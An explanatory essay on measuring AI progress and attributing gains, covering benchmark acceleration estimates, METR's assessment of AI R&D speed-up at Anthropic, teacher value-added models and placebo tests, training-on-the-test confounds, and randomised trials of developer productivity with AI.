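Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, fitted best on three of the four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index built from mathematics questions. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and their line was two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. On the fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

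Lewis thinks the three measures that agree may share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. In Epoch's index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice if the fit doesn't penalise large values. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and models' progress sped up at about the point where they finished the short set. WeirdML, which doesn't combine two sets in this way, showed no acceleration.

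Lewis admits that this evidence is inconclusive, because the newer benchmarks may just be more discriminating, which the index already allows for. Epoch offers two explanations for WeirdML. The benchmark allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Progress in mathematics and coding probably did speed up in 2024, but the size of the increase is less certain.

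### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A ratio of two slopes can have practical consequences. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the company's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. To meet it, the company must observe or expect that speed, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

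METR published those findings the same week in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

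The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers chance variation under one analysis, but the range across analyses extends much closer to 1. METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

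The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no change in the rate before or after. The unreleased models rule that out, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph without the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. If so, part of the year's gain was a one-time jump, and a forecast that extends the 1.9-fold rate would be too high.

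None of these estimates tests whether an AECI point represents the same amount of ability across the whole scale. dprkay puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. If a point near the top of the scale represented half as much ability as a point lower down, the acceleration would almost vanish. METR mentions that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the data are also weakest at the top of the scale.

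METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion, including its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The rate of improvement roughly doubled only once for each company's models, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Both increases might come from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If so, Anthropic's new rate should stay roughly constant, whereas it should keep rising if AI speeds up research that then produces better AI.

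Errors in the ratio also grow when people use it to calculate other estimates. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because growth in computing power has not sped up. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty. With a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a labour speed-up of only about 3 times.

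The public evidence is good enough to say that Anthropic's models have improved faster on its tests since October 2025, but too weak to say whether the company is above or below a threshold of two.

### A check to run on a claimed speed-up

A tester can find out in a spreadsheet how much a claim depends on the scale. Suppose the best models, released six months apart, score 130, 134, 138, 142, 149 and 156 on an index. The rate was 8 points a year up to the fourth model and 14 afterwards, a ratio of 1.75. To bend the scale, replace each score with

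bent score = (exp(k × d) − 1) / k, where k = ln(w)/26

Here d is the number of points above the first model, 26 is the distance from the first model to the last, and w is how much a point at the top is worth compared with a point at the bottom. When w is 1, the scores stay as they are.

| Worth of a top point (w) | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4 | 23.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 1.75 |
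| 1/2 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

A factor of two in either direction is a sensible first try, since Lewis found that newer benchmarks had 1.5 to 2 times the discrimination of older ones. In this example, there is still a speed-up if a top point is worth half or twice as much as a bottom one, but its size is no longer 1.75. The speed-up disappears only if a top point is worth about a third of a bottom one.

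The tester should then check whether chance could explain the difference between the two rates. If models typically land 2 points above or below the trend, that difference has a standard error of about 4 points a year. A steady trend would produce a difference of 6 or more about 7% of the time, and more often if the tester chose the date of the break after seeing the scores. To allow for that choice, the tester can simulate a thousand steady trends with the same release dates and scatter, search each one for its best breakpoint, and count how many show a speed-up at least as large as the real one. The tester should also repeat the calculation leaving out one family of models at a time, and again with a one-off jump in place of a change in slope. If the speed-up holds up in all these checks, the tester can report that progress has probably sped up, and give the ratio as 1.2 to 2.5 rather than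 1.75.

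## Find out what caused the gain

A developer that has measured a gain usually wants to credit it to something, such as a new training method. American school districts have tried to credit gains in students' test scores to teachers, using value-added models. These models credit a teacher, school or other cause with the part of a score gain that other factors do not predict. *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reports that by the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states that were introducing new teacher evaluations used such a model or a similar measure. The results could affect a teacher's pay or job, so researchers have argued for years about whether the results reflect what teachers do.

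### How a value-added model works

The basic model is

this year's score = a × last year's score + b × pupil characteristics + teacher effect + error

Scores are in standard deviations from the grade average. Suppose a is 0.7 and coming from a poor family lowers the expected score by 0.1. With an average teacher, a poor pupil who scored −0.5 last year should score −0.45 this year. If the pupil scores −0.15 instead, the score is 0.3 above the prediction. If the 25 pupils in the class average 0.2 above their predictions, the raw estimate of the teacher's effect is 0.2.

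Some of that 0.2 is luck, especially in a small class. Most researchers therefore shrink each estimate towards the mean of zero by multiplying it by

shrinkage factor = T / (T + P/n)

T is the variance of the true teacher effects, P is the variance of pupils' scores around their predictions within a class, and n is the number of pupils. If T is 0.02 and P is 0.5, the factor for 25 pupils is 0.5, and the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. For a class of five, the factor is 0.17 and the estimate falls to 0.03. Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it pulls the estimate for an excellent teacher with few pupils towards the middle.

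Shrinkage reduces the effect of luck, but not of unfair comparisons. If a principal always gives one teacher the pupils whose parents pay for tutors, and the model has no data on tutoring, the teacher gets credit for the tutors' work. More years of data make this estimate look more certain but don't correct it.

### Teachers who seemed to change the past

In a placebo test, a researcher applies a method to a case where the true effect is known to be zero. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein did this with several common value-added models, using them to estimate the effect of pupils' future teachers on their earlier gains. The estimates should have been close to zero, but they were large.

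Schools could produce this result by grouping pupils. If a principal puts the pupils who improved most in fourth grade into one fifth-grade class, their fifth-grade teacher will seem to have caused that earlier improvement. The pupils may then gain less in fifth grade because of regression to the mean, which would make the teacher's real rating lower than she deserves.

Other researchers then questioned the test itself. Goldhaber and Chaplin, in *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, found that it produced large future-teacher effects even when pupils were assigned to classes at random. They also pointed out that grouping does not always cause bias. If a principal groups pupils only by last year's score, future teachers will seem to affect earlier scores, but a model that includes last year's score already accounts for the grouping. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique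 of teacher value-added models*, found that the tests perform poorly in small samples, and that none of them works well if the model of how pupils learn is wrong. Rothstein's result was a good reason to look for bias, but it could not show how much there was.

### Random assignment and teachers who moved

An experiment can measure the bias directly. Kane and Staiger (2008) randomly assigned teachers to classrooms within schools in Los Angeles. Bitler and colleagues report that value-added estimates from ordinary classes generally predicted the experimental results without bias, and that a larger project, Measures of Effective Teaching, later found the same. But these experiments compared teachers within schools, and we can't infer from them whether the estimates are fair in places that did not take part.

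Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, looked for a natural substitute for random assignment. They had 18 million test results from more than 2.5 million children in a large school district, later identified as New York City, and tax records for many of the parents. When a teacher leaves a grade, the next group of pupils gets a different set of teachers, although the families are much the same. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade teachers with estimated effects of 0, 0 and 0.3. If the best one leaves and an average teacher takes over, the average effect falls by 0.1, so the next group's scores should also fall by 0.1. If they fall by only 0.06, the estimates exaggerate the difference between teachers by 40% of its apparent size. Chetty and colleagues call this forecast bias:

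forecast bias = 1 − (actual change in scores / predicted change)

They estimated a forecast bias of 2.6%, with an upper confidence limit of 9.1%. To find out which information mattered most, they repeated the analysis with simpler models. A model that controlled only for pupils' own earlier scores had a forecast bias of about 5%, and models without earlier scores had a bias of more than 40%. They also found that leaving out parents' income and other tax data caused a bias of at most 0.3%. Children of richer parents had slightly better teachers, but earlier test scores already accounted for most of the difference between these children and others.

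Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the study in North Carolina and got almost the same main result. He then ran another placebo test, replacing pupils' scores with their scores from the year before they met the new teachers. Those earlier scores should not depend on which teachers arrive or leave afterwards. Each slope in the table is the change in average scores per unit change in the teachers' estimated effects.

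| Scores | Place | Slope without bias | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year | New York | 1 | 0.97 |
| End of year | North Carolina | 1 | 1.03 |
| Year before | North Carolina | 0 | 0.14 |
| Gain over the year | North Carolina | 1 | 0.89 |
| End of year, with all classrooms included | North Carolina | 1 | 0.90 |

Better teachers were therefore arriving at the same time as better-prepared pupils. Rothstein thinks this is mostly because the original method left out classrooms whose teachers had no estimate from other years, and those classrooms were not a random selection. His preferred estimate of forecast bias is about 15%.

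Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, rejected this criticism, arguing that the placebo test fails even when the design is valid because the same test scores enter both sides of the comparison. If a fourth-grade teacher has a lucky year and then moves up to fifth grade with the same pupils, the luck raises both the teacher's estimated effect and the pupils' earlier scores. The two are then correlated even if the school did nothing to match better teachers with higher-scoring pupils. They also argued that Rothstein's way of filling in the missing teachers creates bias, since they got results close to their original ones when they used only schools with no missing teachers.

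Rothstein answered the first argument by showing that the correlation also appears when he predicts pupils' scores only from characteristics such as race and eligibility for free school meals. A teacher's lucky year cannot change these characteristics, so it is hard to dismiss the whole correlation as an artefact. The disagreement about missing teachers is harder to settle, because either way of treating them requires an assumption that researchers cannot test with the data.

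The two sides' estimates are closer than their dispute suggests. If a model credits teachers with raising scores by 0.14 standard deviations, their true average effect is about 0.136 on Chetty and colleagues' estimate and 0.119 on Rothstein's. But individual ratings can be much further off, because forecast bias is an average over many teachers. Rothstein estimates that the variance of the bias is 10% to 35% of the variance of teachers' true effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.14, sorting alone typically moves a rating by 0.04 to 0.08. Forecast bias can even be zero while individual ratings are wrong, if better teachers tend to get pupils who are harder to teach in ways the model misses.

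### "Effects" on pupils' height

Bitler and colleagues used a different kind of placebo. They applied the standard models to estimate how much New York's fourth- and fifth-grade teachers affected their pupils' height. A teacher one standard deviation above average seemed to make fourth graders about two thirds of an inch taller, or 0.22 standard deviations. The corresponding effects on test scores were 0.29 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.26 in English.

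Chance differences between small groups of pupils explain only part of this. When Bitler and colleagues randomly reassigned pupils to teachers 499 times, the spurious effects on height had a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The rest came from something that affected whole classes. For example, if a school measured one class with their shoes on, all the pupils in it would seem to have grown more than they had, and a larger class would not have reduced the error.

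The solution was to treat such shared errors as a separate source of noise. If C is the variance of errors that affect a whole class in one year, the shrinkage factor becomes

shrinkage factor = T / (T + C + P/n)

With the earlier figures and a C of 0.01, the factor for 25 pupils falls from 0.5 to 0.4. To estimate C, researchers need several classes for each teacher, because a real effect should recur from year to year, unlike a measuring error. Teachers' estimated effects on mathematics in successive years correlated at 0.44 to 0.59, depending on the grade and model. The correlation for height was close to zero or slightly negative. Most models that allowed for class-wide errors estimated teachers' effect on height at zero, and the estimate from the remaining one was no larger than chance would produce.

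This is reassuring for research that uses several years of data, but less so for the annual ratings that districts want, because a single year's result cannot separate a teacher's unusually good year from a lucky class. Height is also a poor test for bias from grouping, because a placebo outcome can only detect errors that would affect it. More than 60% of the schools seemed to group pupils by earlier mathematics scores, but only about 10% seemed to group them by height. A model could therefore correctly show no teacher effect on height and still include the advantages of a stronger class in its estimate of a teacher's effect.

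### Using the ratings to judge one teacher

The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) said that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' scores to teachers. It asked for a measure of precision with every estimate and warned that a rating may reflect causes the model leaves out. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* read the statement as describing the models' strengths and weaknesses, not as arguing for or against their use. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) announced a statement that also warned users about the models' limits.

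Defenders reply that a small share of the variation can still matter a lot. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff estimated that a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises pupils' earnings at age 28 by about 1%, and that replacing a teacher from the bottom 5% with an average one would add more than $250,000 to the present value of a class's lifetime income. If these figures are right, the best-rated teachers do more than prepare pupils for the test. Rothstein found that adding controls for pupils' backgrounds reduced the long-term effects by 33% to 80%, depending on the outcome, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Defenders can also point out that sending trained observers into every classroom is expensive, whereas districts already have the test scores.

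In Houston, teachers and their union sued the school district in federal court. The district rated teachers with software from the company SAS and used the ratings in decisions about dismissal. In May 2017 a judge allowed one of the teachers' claims to go to trial, because SAS kept its formulas secret and teachers could not check their own scores for mistakes. The judge rejected the argument that the ratings were too irrational to use at all. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The court never decided whether the scores were biased.

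Researchers now largely agree that value-added estimates contain real information about teachers, provided the model includes earlier test scores. They still disagree about how much bias remains. Rothstein calculates that even in a favourable case, bias would put about a quarter of teachers in the wrong category. The results also depend on the score scale, as the earlier example of two pupils showed. The estimates are therefore more useful for studying whether teachers matter, or whether a training programme worked across hundreds of teachers, than for deciding whether to dismiss a particular teacher.

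### Give every model the same preparation

An AI developer has a similar problem when it credits a gain to a new training method. The new model may also have had more training on tasks like those in the test, better tools, or more computation per answer. The first is the hardest to check, because developers rarely publish their training data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to check it without seeing the data. They tested 56 base models, which developers have trained on text but not yet turned into chat assistants. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data. Their statistical model resembles a value-added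 model, with the computing used in training in place of last year's score and the model's age in place of the teacher:

accuracy = guessing rate + slope × log(compute) above a threshold + lead of newer models

For the same amount of computing, newer models scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each test, which could easily be chance. The older models had gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had some.

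Practice did not bring every model to the same level, so the tests could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Models trained with more computation still scored higher after practice, and the statistical model explained 96% to 99% of the variation.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the method on a gain whose cause they knew. They copied the older models and gave only the copies practice. The copies led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When both groups got the same further practice, the copies' lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test. This shows that equal preparation can remove an advantage that came from practice.

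They also changed how they asked the questions. On MMLU, a model normally sees four lettered options and picks one. On ARC and HellaSwag, it usually sees no options, and the tester checks which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Options hidden | Options shown | Options shown, after equal preparation |
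|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models were most likely better at answering multiple-choice questions. They did not lead on MMLU when the options were hidden, as they should have if they had known more. They also gained a similar lead on ARC and HellaSwag when only the format changed, which should not have happened if their advantage came from memorising MMLU's questions.

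The comparison doesn't show that AI models stopped improving in 2023. It holds computing constant, so it leaves out gains from training larger models for longer. It also covers base models of up to 70 billion parameters, most of them now several years old, although 36 instruction and chat models gave similar results. A gain from practice is still useful to someone who needs the practised skill, so a hospital that wants answers to multiple-choice questions can choose the newer model regardless of why it does better. The cause matters when someone expects the gain to extend to other work.

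Checking for leaked questions is not enough to show what caused a gain, because a model can become much better at Terminal-Bench by practising hundreds of different terminal tasks, none of which overlaps with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check for leaks, in which the developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can find a training task that copies a test item, but it cannot rule out gains from practising similar tasks.

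### Divide a gain among its causes

A developer that still has the old model can change one thing at a time. Suppose the old model scored 40% on a test of agent tasks and its successor scores 60% with better tools and a larger token budget. The developer runs the test three more times, twice with copies of the models that have had the same extra practice.

| Model | Tools and budget | Extra practice | Score | Logits |
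|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | No | 40% | −0.41 |
| Old | New | No | 50% | 0.00 |
| New | New | No | 60% | 0.41 |
| Old | New | Yes | 57% | 0.28 |
| New | New | Yes | 61% | 0.45 |

The tools and budget account for half of the 0.81-logit gain. The other half came with the new model, but its lead over the old model shrinks from 0.41 logits to 0.17 when both get the same practice. So about 0.24 logits of the gain probably came from practice on this kind of task, and 0.17 from something else in the new model. Running the new model with the old tools would show whether the tools help both models equally. If they don't, the share credited to each change depends on which is made first, as it did in METR's revision.

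Outside testers can usually run the models without extra practice, but many developers do not let others fine-tune their best models. Testers can still change the format, for example by asking for short written answers instead of multiple choice. If most of the new model's lead disappears, the lead depended on the format. If the lead remains, practice on the same subject matter could still be the cause.

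### Placebo tests for a training method

The height study suggests testing an outcome that the supposed cause should not affect. Suppose a developer credits a gain in bug fixing to new bug-fixing exercises, which should make little difference to translation into Swahili. If the new model gained 0.40 logits on bug fixing and 0.35 on translation, the likely cause is something that helps with both, such as an increase in model size.

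The placebo needs to be chosen as carefully here as in schools. A longer time limit for agents would help with bugs but not with translation, where the model answers at once, so the developer could not detect its effect with the translation test. A better placebo would be another long agent task with the same tools and time limit, such as organising a set of invoices. If the score on invoices also rises, the developer should check the tools and time limit before crediting the exercises.

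An error that shifts every score in a testing session can look like a difference between models. If a slow server or another fault typically moves all the scores in a session by 3 points, and each of two models makes 1,000 attempts in a single separate session at a success rate near 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points. Spreading each model's attempts over ten separate sessions lowers that to 2.6 points. Running both models in every session is better still, because a fault that affects them equally cancels out.

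As in Rothstein's test, we can check whether the gain appeared before its supposed cause. Developers often save copies of a model during training, so they can test it before and after a new stage. Suppose they used the new method only in the last stage. Before that stage, the old model scored 30% and the new one 38%. Afterwards they scored 50% and 60%. The new model's lead was already 0.36 logits before the method began, and it grew only to 0.41. We can therefore credit the method with about 0.05 logits, if the new model would otherwise have gained as much from the last stage as the old one did. That assumption is safer when the two models start from similar scores, since equal gains on one scale may be unequal on another.

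### Random assignment when the pupil can be copied

A developer can test whether a new training method caused a gain by copying a partly trained model and continuing to train the copies in different ways. It could make six copies, choose three at random to get the new method, and give the other three the old one, with the same amount of data and computing for each. Each copy should also be trained on its data in a different random order, because the same method can give slightly different results each time.

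Chance alone would give the three copies trained with the new method the three highest scores once in 20 times, because there are 20 ways to choose three copies from six. The logic is the same as when shuffling pupils among teachers, and the same comparison works in trials of people who use AI. With only six copies, though, the developer could easily miss a gain of 2 points. If the scores of copies trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points.

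Training six copies of a leading model is very expensive, so developers usually run such experiments on smaller ones. Random assignment then shows what the method did to the small model, but the developer has to assume it does about as much for the large one. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes gives some evidence about whether that assumption holds. If the gain falls from 6 points to 4 to 2 as the models get larger, it may disappear at full size.

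A developer that can afford only one large training run can instead choose at random which kinds of task the model practises. Suppose it has practice material for 40 kinds of task. It picks 20 at random, includes only those in the training data, and tests the model on all 40. If scores rise by 15 points on the practised kinds and 6 on the others, practice on a particular kind of task added about 9 points. The true effect of practice could be larger, because practising one kind of task may also improve scores on the kinds left out.

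## Measure people who work with AI

Nobody can copy a person the way a developer can copy a model, and people who work with AI usually choose which tasks to give it. Many give it harder work as it improves, so the overall success rate can fall even as the rate on every kind of task rises.

### Adjust for the mix of tasks

Take a user who brings 100 tasks to an AI assistant in month one and another 100 in month six.

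| | Easy tasks | Success on easy | Hard tasks | Success on hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 80 | 90% | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Month six | 40 | 95% | 60 | 50% | 68% |

Hard tasks went from a fifth of the work to three fifths, which pulled the total down by 12 points. To remove the effect of the mix, we apply the month-six success rates to the month-one mix:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

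Success rose by 6 points on the month-one mix. Applying the month-one rates to the month-six mix gives 60%, so the gain on that mix is 8 points. It is larger because success rose more on hard tasks, and the month-six mix has more of them. Both figures are correct, but anyone who reports one should say which mix it uses.

Chance could still explain a single user's 6-point gain, since its standard error is 4.6 points. Ten users with the same pattern would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

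Work can also get easier. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of the total as more casual users signed up, and the time a person would need to do the average task alone fell by about two minutes. An earlier Anthropic report found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so easier requests could have explained part of any rise in the average success rate over those months.

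The adjustment depends on sorting tasks accurately by difficulty. A user who calls a task "hard" because the AI struggled with it has sorted the tasks by their results. Even with fair sorting, the tasks within a category can become harder or easier over time. If month one's hard tasks would take a person two hours and month six's would take eight, the rise from 40% to 50% understates the improvement. It is safer to write down each task before the AI attempts it, then have someone rate both sets by the same rubric without knowing which month each task came from.

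If the old assistant is still available, a company can check the ratings by sending it a random tenth of the month-six tasks. Suppose it succeeds on 35% of the hard ones, compared with 40% in month one. Then the hard tasks have become a little harder, so the gain on them is 15 points instead of 10.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

The choice of task mix matters much more when AI greatly speeds up some of the work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. With AI, a pull request also takes one hour. The engineer still splits the day equally, so daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each.

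| Measure | Calculation | Increase in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8 | 67% |
| Value | Square root of (documents × pull requests) rises from 1.79 to 4 | 124% |
| New tasks | The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours instead of 8 | 200% |

The value formula is only an example, but the order of the results is more general. Measuring on the old tasks leaves out the benefit of moving to work that AI does well. Measuring on the new tasks includes work that wasn't worth doing without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Value falls between these two results if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. People often don't know how much it helps, and METR accepts that the order could then reverse.

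A fixed list of job categories does not solve the problem, because people can still choose which tasks within each category to give to AI. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%, based on an 80% time saving on about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people bring Claude the particular memos and translations on which it saves the most time, and that saving may not apply to other memos and translations.

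### METR's developer trials

METR tried to keep task choice from biasing the comparison by randomly assigning when developers could use AI. In the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks before METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

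METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR did not trust these estimates. By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

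Random assignment can't correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. If a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, the average saving is 23%. If the developer holds back 30 of those 40, the trial will show a saving of about 11%. Holding back the tasks where AI helps most therefore makes it look less useful than it is, and the bias grows as AI gets better, because people become less willing to work without it.

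Some developers also abandoned tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they dropped the slowest tasks, this too made working without AI look faster than it was. Other problems could have biased the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to tell how long each task took, and some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions.

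In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the public data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's explanation, since the tasks people held back were presumably ones where they expected large savings. TFD reached a rough figure of 20% by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest savings. That figure is a guess about how much selection could matter, because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

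Developers were an estimated 19% slower with AI in the first trial and 18% faster in the second. If the estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is not a very good explanation. Better tools could explain the difference, but so could months of practice with AI, the change in tasks, or the loss of six of the original developers. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but regards the second trial as very weak evidence of how much.

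Assigning AI by person instead of by task would reduce the incentive to hold tasks back, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. A survey is much cheaper. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, the median answer was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubts the size of the increase.

### A model withdrawn for 19 days

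On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. Access did not return until July. Users had not chosen to give the model up, so they could not keep their best tasks out of the comparison in advance. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Most of the Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

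Hua compared changes in the two groups over the same days, a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change for Fable users) − (change for other developers)

The outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests accepted into the project within seven days. If the Fable users' merge rate fell by 3 points when the model disappeared and the others' fell by 2 over the same days, the estimated effect of losing the model would be a 1-point drop. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Having Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). In five ordinary upgrades, where developers chose to switch to a newer model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

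But the merge rate had little room to rise. People who later used Fable 5 were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before it came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, so a merge mostly shows that the author considered the work finished. Two other measures had more room to rise but also showed no clear change. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started near 75% and did not change with access to Fable 5 (−5.8 to +5.8 points). The number merged per week rose by 2.4% after the upgrades (−4.9% to +10.2%).

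Hua suspects that developers mostly use AI for tasks that the older model can already do. A better model would then have little effect on whether the work gets finished, though it might still save time that merges don't record.

The same data show how direct comparisons between models can mislead when people give them different tasks. On seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests that named Opus 4.8 than for those that named Fable 5, the stronger model. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. People often save the strongest model for difficult work. Anthropic found that Claude.ai users were 1.5 points more likely to choose Opus, then its strongest class of model, for every extra $10 an hour that a task would earn in the labour market.

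### One task for everyone

Researchers can prevent participants from holding back tasks by assigning the task themselves. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4).

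Hours are a good unit here because comparing them doesn't require anyone to decide how much more a 40% cut in running time is worth than a 20% cut. But the 1.8 ratio compares two models, and doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also applies to only one level of performance, and might be different for an easier or harder target.

Much of real work involves choosing what to do, which a fixed task doesn't allow. The pilot therefore could not measure the benefit of moving to tasks that suit the new model, or the harm from choosing them badly. It also covered only one task, and adding participants would not make that task more typical. If the true speed-up varies between tasks by a typical factor of 1.5, a task with a speed-up of 1.8 is unremarkable even when the average is only 1.2. Optimisation may well show a larger speed-up than most tasks, since recent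 Claude models have been unusually good at it.

The pilot and Hua's study can both be right. Fable 5 might nearly halve the time needed for a demanding optimisation problem without changing the merge rate, if developers would have finished most of their everyday pull requests with either model. The studies also compared Fable 5 with different older models, Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8. Someone deciding whether to buy the new model for a team should find out how much of the team's work resembles the optimisation task.

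### Separate the person's skill from the AI's contribution

Random assignment balances the participants' skill between groups, but doesn't measure it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used an item response model to estimate people's skill alone, their skill with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. They had data on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without help. In simplified form, the approach is

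log-odds without AI = solo ability − difficulty

log-odds with AI = joint ability + AI contribution − difficulty

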